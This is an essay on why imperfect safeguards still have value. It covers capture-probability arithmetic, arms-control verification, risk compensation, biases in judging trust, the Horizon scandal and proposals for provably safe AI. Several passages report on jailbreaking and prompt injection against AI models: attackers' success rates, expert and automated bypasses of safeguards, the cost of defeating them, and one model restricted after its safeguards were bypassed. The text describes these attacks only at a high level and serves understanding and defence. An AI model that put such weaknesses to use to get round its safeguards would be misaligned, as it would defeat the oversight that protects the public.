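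A perfectionist might prefer a single safeguard with a proof that it works. Christianson, in *More Security or Less Insecurity (Transcript of Discussion)*, a 2010 talk on computer security, warned that such proofs depend on assumptions. A designer who assumes that hardware is tamper-proof, for example, has decided not to consider that someone might extract the secret from it. If the assumption is wrong, the system can go from completely secure to completely insecure. An audience member contrasted this with a mechanism held together by three bolts, which still works if somebody forgets one. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the assumption behind a "perfect" safeguard is false, the safeguard's expected failure rate is higher than the 1.1 per cent of the three imperfect layers.

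AI developers also use layers of safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters when they build models into products, and monitor how people use them after release. It illustrates these layers with a Swiss cheese diagram. But people who want to misuse a model deliberately search for a way through the holes, rather than relying on them to line up by chance.

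### An adversary who keeps trying

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of an intruder's attempts. Over 100 attempts, the intruder's chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

A safeguard that blocked 99.9 per cent of attempts would only force the intruder to make 1,000 attempts for the same chance of getting through. If the intruder loses nothing by trying, the objection is nearly right, because the safeguard will eventually fail against the person it is there to stop.

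Now suppose that after each failed attempt the defender has a 20 per cent chance of catching the intruder and stopping them for good. On any attempt, the intruder succeeds with probability 0.01, fails and is out of the game with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, and otherwise gets to try again. The chance that they ever succeed is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) = 4.8 per cent

If an intruder keeps trying until they succeed or are caught, their overall chance of success is p / (p + (1 − p)c), where p is the chance of success on each attempt and c is the chance of capture after each failure. When p is 1 per cent, the overall chance is about 17 per cent if c is 5 per cent, and 2 per cent if c is 50 per cent. An alarm that makes capture more likely can therefore add more protection than a much stronger lock, even if the alarm doesn't block any attempts.

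This depends on stopping the person, not just the attempt. An intruder who can open a new account each time the defender closes one gets a fresh 4.8 per cent chance with every account. Twenty accounts would bring the intruder's overall chance back up to 63 per cent. Twenty separate intruders would have the same combined chance if the defender loses when any one of them succeeds.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past AI safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts at prompt injection, which means giving a model text designed to get round its safeguards. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each attempt would succeed 6.7 per cent of the time. So a safeguard that stops 93 per cent of single attempts can still fail half the time against someone who makes ten. If attackers also had a 20 per cent chance of being caught and stopped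 after each failure, their chance of success over ten attempts would fall to about 25 per cent.

The models in that comparison were released between April 2024 and July 2025, and some newer ones do better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91 per cent for resisting known attacks that arrive through search results and other software tools, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-5.1. These scores are weaker evidence of how well the models would resist new attacks.

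A defender can also block a larger share of attempts, but this usually inconveniences honest people. Christianson observed that shopkeepers could eliminate shoplifting with dogs and armed guards but would lose all their customers. They therefore tolerate some theft, perhaps up to 3 per cent of turnover. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but admits they can hinder harmless users.

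SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside test of the same model's biology safeguards, found that it refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests and answered 99 per cent of safe ones. The best models in the test refused over 90 per cent of high-risk requests. A model could refuse all of them by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

One way to limit the burden on honest users is to be stricter with people who have already aroused suspicion. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by refusing a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If failed attempts make an account look suspicious, later attempts from that account are less likely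 to work.

### A violator who counts the cost

A safeguard can also work without blocking anything, if it makes breaking the rules a bad bet. Let B be what a violator gains by cheating, C the penalty for cheating, and q the chance of detection. If detection also takes away the gain, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − q)B − qC

This is negative when q is greater than B / (B + C). The formula has the same form as the trust threshold, but here the violator is placing the bet.

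Suppose the water company could save £300,000 by not replacing its filters and the penalty is £2.7 million, which puts the threshold at 10 per cent. An inspectorate that caught only 12 per cent of violations would be a poor way to find dirty filters, but it would still give the company a reason to replace them. If the penalty were only £300,000, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations to have the same effect.

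If violators keep the gain even after detection, the threshold rises to B / C. Even certain detection will then not deter them if the penalty is smaller than the gain. In Gujarat, for example, auditors could save more by skipping measurements than they could lose in accuracy pay.

Deterrence also requires violators to know roughly how likely they are to be caught and to care about the penalty, and a company close to bankruptcy may not care.

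### Perfect and effective verification

During the Cold War, American politicians argued about how good verification had to be before the United States could safely sign an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. No treaty could meet a standard of detecting every violation. In 1988, the Senate was considering the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator advising President Reagan, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States would detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit of it.

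Nitze's standard can tolerate small violations because large ones are harder to hide. Suppose a country hides missiles in separate places and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. If the country hid 20, the chance of finding at least one would be 64 per cent, and if it hid 60, the chance would be 95 per cent. So if one missile would make no difference to the military balance but 60 would, inspectors who miss 95 per cent of missiles could still be effective. This reasoning fails if the country hides all 60 in one mountain, because inspectors would then find either all of them or none.

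Critics doubted that the United States would respond to the violations it found. The strategist Fred Iklé had argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that a violator would worry less about detection than about what happened next, and that democratic governments might be slow to act. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, made a similar case. It argued that Soviet violations had not been deterred and were often militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It also argued that the American debate over how to respond showed that detection was not enough.

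These examples are less one-sided than the Heritage Foundation suggests. The Soviet Union claimed that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile, so the two sides disagreed about whether it was a violation. American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, while it was still being built. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to dismantle it. This was a success by Nitze's standard because the United States, though it had waited six years, had denied the Soviet Union a working radar.

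The critics later had a better example in the INF Treaty itself. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts how the Obama administration began raising concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, while Russia repeatedly denied any violation. Russia later deployed several battalions with the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the violation, but the United States had not stopped Russia from benefiting from it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so this was not a test of its full safeguards. But more inspections would not have solved the main problem, which was that Russia did not expect serious consequences if it was caught.

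Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, separates three questions: whether anyone can detect a violation, who decides whether one has occurred, and what should happen next. Ifft thinks the response is probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. A treaty's drafters can make detection more likely by requiring more inspections, but they cannot guarantee that a future government will be willing to act.

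Even so, the alternative to an imperfect treaty is often no treaty, and therefore no inspections. A witness told a U.S. House hearing that violations were easier to expose, counter and reverse inside the INF Treaty than outside it. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ifft reports that both countries used their full quotas and had exchanged over 3,000 notifications about their weapons, and that the United States certified Russia as compliant based on the information it had at the end of 2012. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the arrangement, but the United States kept what it had learned from it.

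Ifft also says that nobody could ever certify with complete confidence that the world has no hidden nuclear weapons. How much this matters depends on how many weapons are allowed. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, so ten hidden ones would have made little difference. If a future treaty limited each side to ten, a country that hid ten more would have twice as many as its rival. As countries disarm, smaller violations become militarily significant, so verification has to be closer to perfect to be effective.

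### When the objection succeeds

The objection is strongest when a single breach is irreversible. If a hospital leaks its patients' medical records, catching the thief will not make the records secret again. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of such a leak from 10 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Small risks accumulate, as in the argument about ruin, so the chance of at least one leak over fifty years is still 39 per cent with the safeguard, compared with 99.5 per cent without it. The safeguard is worth having, but it may not be good enough to justify keeping records that the hospital doesn't need.

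This distinction answers much of the objection that a safeguard that sometimes fails is worthless. A safeguard can be well worth having and still leave the activity too risky to go ahead. People who reject an activity because its safeguards are inadequate may be right, but it doesn't follow that those already engaged in it would be just as well off without the safeguards.

A safeguard may be worth little against an adversary who can practise unseen. If a burglar buys the same lock and practises on it at home, the chance of capture in the earlier formula drops to zero, because the only attempt the owner might notice is the one that works. Open-weight AI models create this problem because anyone can download them and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, use and modify them without any oversight by the developer. If all the safeguards also share a flaw, an adversary can take as long as they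 need to find it and then defeat every layer at once.

The remaining problem is that a safeguard can make people careless. Suppose it halves the risk each time someone does something dangerous, but people respond by doing it three times as often. The total harm is then 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 times what it was before, even though the safeguard works as designed.

More harm does not always mean that people are worse off. A mountain road with new crash barriers may have more accidents because many more people can now use it to get to work. But someone who lives beside the road and never drives gets the extra traffic without the benefit.

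### Do people take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument famous in 1975. The United States had required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices since the mid-1960s, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

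Peltzman had only a few years of data from after the rules came in, and his comparison between states did not show the same shift in deaths from occupants to pedestrians. Later researchers could compare states that introduced compulsory seat-belt laws at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) did this for American road deaths from 1983 to 1997. If belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since belts did not protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this. Belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government had claimed.

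Other studies have found that people do take more risks, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional drivers in NASCAR, an American stock-car racing series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but that injuries still fell. The strongest support for Peltzman comes from an experiment with taxis in Munich, in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes and others did not. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and left less room for error. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found no significant difference between the two groups' accident rates.

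Drivers can notice better brakes every time they slow down, and can use them to drive faster. A seat belt doesn't change how the car handles, which may be why it seems to have less effect on how people drive. Cycle helmets are similar. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

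A more direct test comes from the PROUD trial, in which McCormack and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men at English clinics to receive a drug that prevents HIV infection either immediately or after a year. The men knew whether they were taking it, so they could change their behaviour. Some of those on the drug may have taken more sexual risks, but only three in that group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that had to wait. Allowing for how long each group was followed, the drug reduced infections by 86 per cent. This figure already includes the effect of any extra risks. To cancel that reduction, the men would have had to expose themselves to roughly seven times as much risk.

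These results suggest that a safeguard's designers should expect some extra risk-taking, especially if users can feel the protection and benefit from taking more risk. They do not support a general assumption that people will take enough extra risk to make a safeguard worthless. All of these studies are about individuals, so they are weaker evidence about institutions, such as whether a government will cut its own inspections because a company has hired an auditor.

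### The effort needed to defeat AI safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards that AI companies use to stop people from misusing their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to defeat the other's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but its experts defeated the safeguards of every system they tested.

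The 40-fold difference comes from comparing two models, so it does not show that safeguards across the industry improved that much. AISI found that the safeguards on some recent models took very little effort to defeat, and most safeguards were much weaker outside biology. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into them, and more capable models did not reliably have stronger ones.

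*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no way to get such help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to defeat, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold. Attackers will usually choose whichever capable model is cheapest to defeat, so strong safeguards on two models protect the public less if a similarly capable one is easy to defeat.

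Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems. Developers are also automating their searches for weaknesses, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for them in GPT-5.6.

Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards had failed before FAR.AI tested the model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because someone had bypassed the safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the problem had been dealt with, and that Anthropic made the model available again the next day. Anthropic could withdraw and repair the model because it controlled access. It could not have done this with an open-weight model.

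AISI argues that safeguards that cannot prevent all misuse can still delay it, giving governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. How much time they gain depends partly on how quickly developers discover breaches. A safeguard that cost $14,000 to breach would put off a casual user but not a well-funded group. If that group published its method, others could use it for almost nothing until the developer fixed the flaw.

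## Common errors in judging trust

Cutting a risk of injury from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 prevents as many injuries as cutting it from 5 to zero, yet people often offer to pay several times as much for the second reduction. Preferences like this can make an imperfect institution or device look worse than it is. Other errors lead people to overrate institutions and devices, and in Britain such errors helped to convict hundreds of innocent people.

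### Paying extra for certainty

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a general tendency to give extra weight to sure things, which they called the certainty effect. They offered 95 people an imaginary choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the sure money. But 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000 when the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, which should not change the preference of anyone who weighs each outcome by its probability.

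But certainty is not always attractive. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

Kahneman and Tversky also described an insurance policy that cost half the usual premium but had only an even chance of covering a loss. If a loss went uncovered, the customer got the premium back. Eighty per cent turned the policy down, although under standard economic theory anyone who finds ordinary insurance barely worth buying should prefer it. In 1997 Tversky, Peter Wakker and Richard Thaler found that people wanted more than 20 per cent off the premium to accept a 1 per cent chance that an insurer would not pay. Under the standard theory, a discount slightly above 1 per cent should usually be enough.

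The 1979 results have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions. They replicated 94 per cent of the results for individual questions and 12 of the 13 comparisons between them, though some effects were weaker than in the original study.

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, looked for a similar effect in shopping. They interviewed about 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in North Carolina about a fictional insecticide costing $10 or a toilet cleaner costing $2. Each product caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning or eye burns, and each kind occurred 15 times per 10,000 bottles. They asked how much more people would pay for safer versions.

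| Cut in both risks, per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Economic theory predicts that each further cut in risk is worth slightly less than the one before. The cut from 10 to 5 fits that prediction, but people would pay four to eleven times as much for the next cut, from 5 to zero. They disliked added risk even more. When interviewers proposed raising both risks from 15 to 16, 62 to 77 per cent of each group said they would not buy the product at any discount.

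Part of the premium for zero risk is defensible. Viscusi and colleagues point out that removing a risk completely also removes the worry and the effort of thinking about it. For example, a parent can stop locking the cupboard if the toilet cleaner is harmless, but not if it is only half as risky. But people may also pay too much because they overestimate small risks, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Respondents also had to imagine that the risk really was zero. Outside a survey, a manufacturer's claim of zero risk is uncertain, so it should be worth less.

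### Cleaning up one site completely

Paying extra for a safe toilet cleaner costs only the buyer, but a public official with the same preference can leave other people at risk. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) sent a questionnaire to American legislators, judges, company executives, environmentalists, economists and waste experts. It described two landfills, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year in a large city and the other causing 4 in a smaller city, and asked people to rank three plans that cost the same. Only one plan reduced either city's cases to zero.

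In one version of the question, every plan prevented 6 cases of cancer a year, and 18 per cent of people ranked the plan with the complete clean-up first. This was harmless, since no other plan prevented more cases. In the other version, the complete clean-up prevented only 5 cases a year while the alternatives still prevented 6. Even so, 42 per cent did not rank it last, and 11 per cent ranked it first, which means they would have accepted an extra case every year to have one site completely clean.

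Experts and economists were the least likely to show this bias, and legislators, judges and environmentalists the most likely. The exact percentages are unreliable because fewer than half of each group replied, including only 9 per cent of legislators. A complete clean-up can also have benefits that the question left out, such as letting a town build on the land and stop testing the groundwater. People may care less about reaching zero once they see the price. In an American pilot survey that told people what each of five clean-up options would cost their household, the answers suggested that most people would choose less than a complete clean-up.

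### When a safety device causes the harm

In 2003 Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different air bags. A driver in a serious accident had a 2 per cent chance of dying in one car and a 1 per cent chance in the other, but the safer car's air bag added a 0.01 per cent chance of killing the driver by the force of its opening (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015, *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*). If 10,000 drivers had serious accidents in each car, 200 would die in the more dangerous car and about 101 in the safer one, including one killed by the air bag.

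Most people in a study by Koehler and Gershoff preferred a more dangerous car to a safer one whose air bag could itself kill them. When an equal risk came from something other than the air bag, most chose the safer car. Koehler and Gershoff called this "betrayal aversion", although an air bag cannot betray anyone. They found a similar pattern with smoke alarms and, less clearly, with vaccines. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment with 888 Americans in March 2021. Over a third were betrayal averse, which reduced vaccine acceptance by 8 to 26 per cent.

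*Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) suggested that avoiding safety products that can themselves kill may be sensible. Someone might reasonably think it worse to die because of an air bag than in spite of one, but it would have to be enormously worse to justify accepting 100 extra deaths to avoid one caused by the air bag. Koehler and Gershoff's later paper, *Safety First?*, reported five experiments on groups of 120 to 246 volunteers, according to Time. More people picked the safer product when they saw a picture of the risks or were choosing for somebody else. These results also make the preference look less considered, since if a picture of the same numbers can change someone's mind, they probably hadn't taken in the numbers the first time.

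Betrayal aversion is easier to defend when it concerns people. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) asked people in six countries how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a risk, in effect their trust threshold. People were less willing to take the risk when another person decided the outcome than when chance did. Aimone and colleagues put similar questions to 56 American students, who on average required a 53.5 per cent chance of a good outcome from a person and 49.4 per cent from a lottery. This difference was small, but the students varied widely, with about 45 per cent demanding better odds from a person and 32 per cent demanding better odds from the lottery.

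Groups may benefit from having some members who hate betrayal. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, found that groups with such members cooperated more and earned more than groups without them, probably because people betray others less often when they know how much it will hurt. Manufacturers, unlike air bags, can respond to anger. Customers can punish a manufacturer for a dangerous air bag without choosing the more dangerous car, and doing so may make the next air bag safer.

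### Algorithms and self-driving cars

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found a related problem in several experiments on forecasting. Participants predicted things such as how well business students would do on their course, and chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

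It is reasonable to trust a model less after it makes an error, but it is a mistake not to also trust a person less after they make a larger one. One explanation for this mistake is that people want a perfect answer. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people often choose the method they think is most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it is worse on average. That makes sense in a competition where only an exact answer wins, but not when predicting how much chlorine a waterworks will need, where every error does some harm.

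Loss of control is another possible reason. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that they hardly cared how much they could adjust them. Wanting to override a machine is reasonable if the person can catch its worst mistakes. But a small adjustment cannot correct a large mistake, so these people seem to have wanted the feeling of control more than its practical benefits.

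Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, these participants generally had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that people wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than the average driver before using them. The researchers attributed this to people's dislike of algorithms and their belief that they drive better than average.

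Most drivers can be right to believe they are better than average. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 90 have one crash each over some period and 10 dangerous drivers have 11 each. The average is two crashes, so 90 per cent of the drivers are better than average, and a self-driving car would have to be twice as safe as the average driver to match them. Many drivers still overrate themselves, and a dangerous driver who demands a near-perfect car may put other people at risk by continuing to drive.

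People may also worry about who will take the blame after a crash. They can reasonably insist that someone be liable, but liability law and insurance can ensure that without making the car any safer. People also may not always blame the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

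### The fallacy of gray

In *The Fallacy of Gray* (2008), the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises the inference that because nothing is purely black or white, everything is the same shade of gray. Someone makes this mistake about trust if they say that a water company with one contaminated batch in 25 years is no better than a company with one every year, because both have failed.

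Unlike the nirvana fallacy, this error does not depend on comparing anything with an ideal. It can lead to too much trust as easily as too little. A customer who makes it might reject both water companies, while the worse company might use it to claim to be as good as the better one. Comparing how often and how badly each company fails corrects the error in both cases.

### Isolated demands for rigor

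Another error is to apply a standard that almost no claim could meet, but only to claims one wants to defeat. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this error in *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014), using the ancient philosopher Heraclitus's idea that nobody steps into the same river twice. A cattle thief could use that idea to argue that the cow he took is no longer the cow its owner had yesterday, but the same argument would mean that the thief doesn't own any cows either.

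People can hold evidence against their views to a stricter standard without noticing. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it did and one that it did not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side thought the study supporting its own view was better done, even though the researchers had swapped the two studies' methods for some students.

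It can be fair to hold one thing to a stricter standard than another. A nuclear reactor, for instance, needs stronger evidence of safety than a vending machine before people trust it. But someone who demands more evidence from one claimant should be able to name the difference that justifies it, and should demand as much from any other claimant when the same reason applies. For example, a resident who rejects a company's safety tests because the company paid for them should also reject a campaign group's tests if the group paid for those.

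### Learning from an unreliable source

Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* (2022) is about how to treat a source that has misled people before. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News, the conservative American television channel, and sees it report a mass shooting at a baseball stadium. The liberal should believe that the shooting happened, because Fox does not invent events of that kind, but can still doubt what its commentators say about the causes. Alexander advises learning which kinds of falsehood a source will and will not tell.

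This advice can be expressed with likelihood ratios. Suppose a water company always publishes good news when it is true. When the news is false, the company says its water is "safe" half the time, but invents a specific lead reading, which anyone could check, only one time in 50. The general assurance has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the specific reading a ratio of 50, so a reader who starts at 50 per cent should be 67 per cent confident in the assurance but 98 per cent confident in the reading.

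In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that such limits exist but thought Alexander trusted them too much. Sources can change what they are willing to say, and someone who relies on last year's limits may not notice. The method also requires knowledge that many readers don't have. Somebody new to a town, for example, cannot easily tell which kinds of statements the water company would never fake.

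A source can also mislead without saying anything false. If a water company publishes accurate readings for nine substances but leaves out lead, a reader who believes all nine readings may still be drinking lead. So readers should ask whether they believe what a source published, and also what else it would have published if the news were good.

### Using "nothing is perfect" as an excuse

A careless institution could also use every argument made so far against perfectionism. A company that ignored a fault it could have repaired for £50 can say "no system is perfect" as truthfully as one that fixed every fault it could afford to fix. Under a rule like ALARP, the first company would have no excuse.

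People can also trust a system too much because it seems authoritative. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The experiment was small, but it contrasts with Dietvorst's, in which people gave up on a good model after seeing it make mistakes.

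### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to repay shortfalls for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often demanded repayment or prosecuted them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In 2010 a court convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000 and sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

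The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was "robust". When more than 500 claimants sued in the High Court, the Post Office accepted that the system was not perfect but argued that a fault was very unlikely to have caused their losses. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust.

Even a very reliable system would not have justified the Post Office's confidence. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 50 sets of accounts a year and the system gets 99.99 per cent of them right. It will produce 50 false shortfalls a year. If 50 subpostmasters a year steal money, a shortfall is as likely to come from a bug as from a thief. The system's overall accuracy does not show how likely a particular subpostmaster is to be guilty.

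The law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence otherwise.

The change had a sensible reason, since prosecutors could hardly call an expert to vouch for every till receipt. But the Commission also believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Horizon's bugs could produce false shortfalls that a subpostmaster could not explain, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of those bugs. The subpostmasters therefore faced an isolated demand for rigor. They had to find a fault in a system they could not inspect, while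 the Post Office did not have to prove that the system worked.

Requiring proof that software has no bugs would be a perfectionist standard, and hardly any computer evidence would meet it. In 2020 a group including Bev Littlewood and the barrister Paul Marshall made the more practical proposal that anyone relying on a computer's records should first disclose its known faults and show how they manage errors and changes to the system. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining Post Office Horizon convictions, and in January 2025 the government began asking for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly.

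### Checks

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Paying extra for zero risk | Count the harms each option prevents, then name any separate benefit of reaching zero. |
| Rejecting a safety device because it can cause harm | Add up the deaths from every cause, with the device and without it. |
| Giving up on a machine after one mistake | Count the mistakes a person would make on the same cases. |
| Demanding a near-perfect self-driving car | Ask who would be driving otherwise, and how safely. |
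| Treating all imperfect things as equal | Ask how often each one fails and how badly. |
| Making an isolated demand for rigor | Apply the same standard to a claim you would like to be true. |
| Believing or dismissing everything a source says | Ask how likely it is that the source would say this if it were false. |
| Excusing a risk because nothing is perfect | Find the cheapest way to reduce the risk and ask why nobody has done it. |
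| Treating a reputation as proof | Find out who could see a fault, and whether they would have to disclose it. |

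## Whether advanced AI needs guarantees of safety

Few developers of accounting software could prove that their product has no bugs. But some AI researchers want proof of safety, or something close to it, before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. They fear that one serious mistake could make people permanently lose control of such a system.

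Some of the people building AI share this fear. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe for humanity at 25 per cent, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put it at 10 per cent, according to an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a much wider range of views, from Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is far less likely than nuclear holocaust, to Roman Yampolskiy, who puts its chance at 99.99 per cent. These guesses cover different outcomes, as some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one in ten risk from a plane, a drug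 or a reactor.

### Provably safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee that people can control advanced AI. They would use neural networks to discover useful algorithms but generally not to run them, because the networks' inner workings are too messy to verify. AI systems would rewrite each algorithm as ordinary code and prove that it follows rules chosen by people. Computer chips, DNA laboratories and drones would run only code that came with a valid proof.

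Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A superintelligence might write a proof too long for any human to follow, but a program of about 300 lines can check it, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People would therefore not need to trust the system that wrote the code.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement that is true in every possible world fitting a set of axioms can be proved from them. They reason that if a system can't be proved safe, there must be some way to make it do harm, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This works for a computer considered alone, because engineers can completely describe its finite number of states. It is weaker for a computer that acts on the outside world, because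 the lack of a proof then shows only that the system does harm in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be ours. For example, a drug-designing system could be safe because of a fact about human cells that nobody has discovered yet.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell also helped to write a less demanding proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier either shows that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

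"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical assurance, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing comes near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

Despite its name, guaranteed safe AI allows some risk. A proven limit of one failure in a billion would qualify, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how often it will tolerate harms of each size. This standard is probabilistic but has a strict rule about evidence, which they defend with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade once engineers understood the theory better. By contrast, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its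 safeguards within a day of its release.

### What a proof would leave to trust

One early project they suggest is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers would first write the specification, a list of forbidden sequences. They would then build the world model, a mathematical description of how the machine turns a customer's order into DNA. Finally, a program would search for a proof that no possible order produces a listed sequence, and a small checker would confirm every step. The proof would be better evidence than any number of test orders, because it would cover orders that nobody had thought to try.

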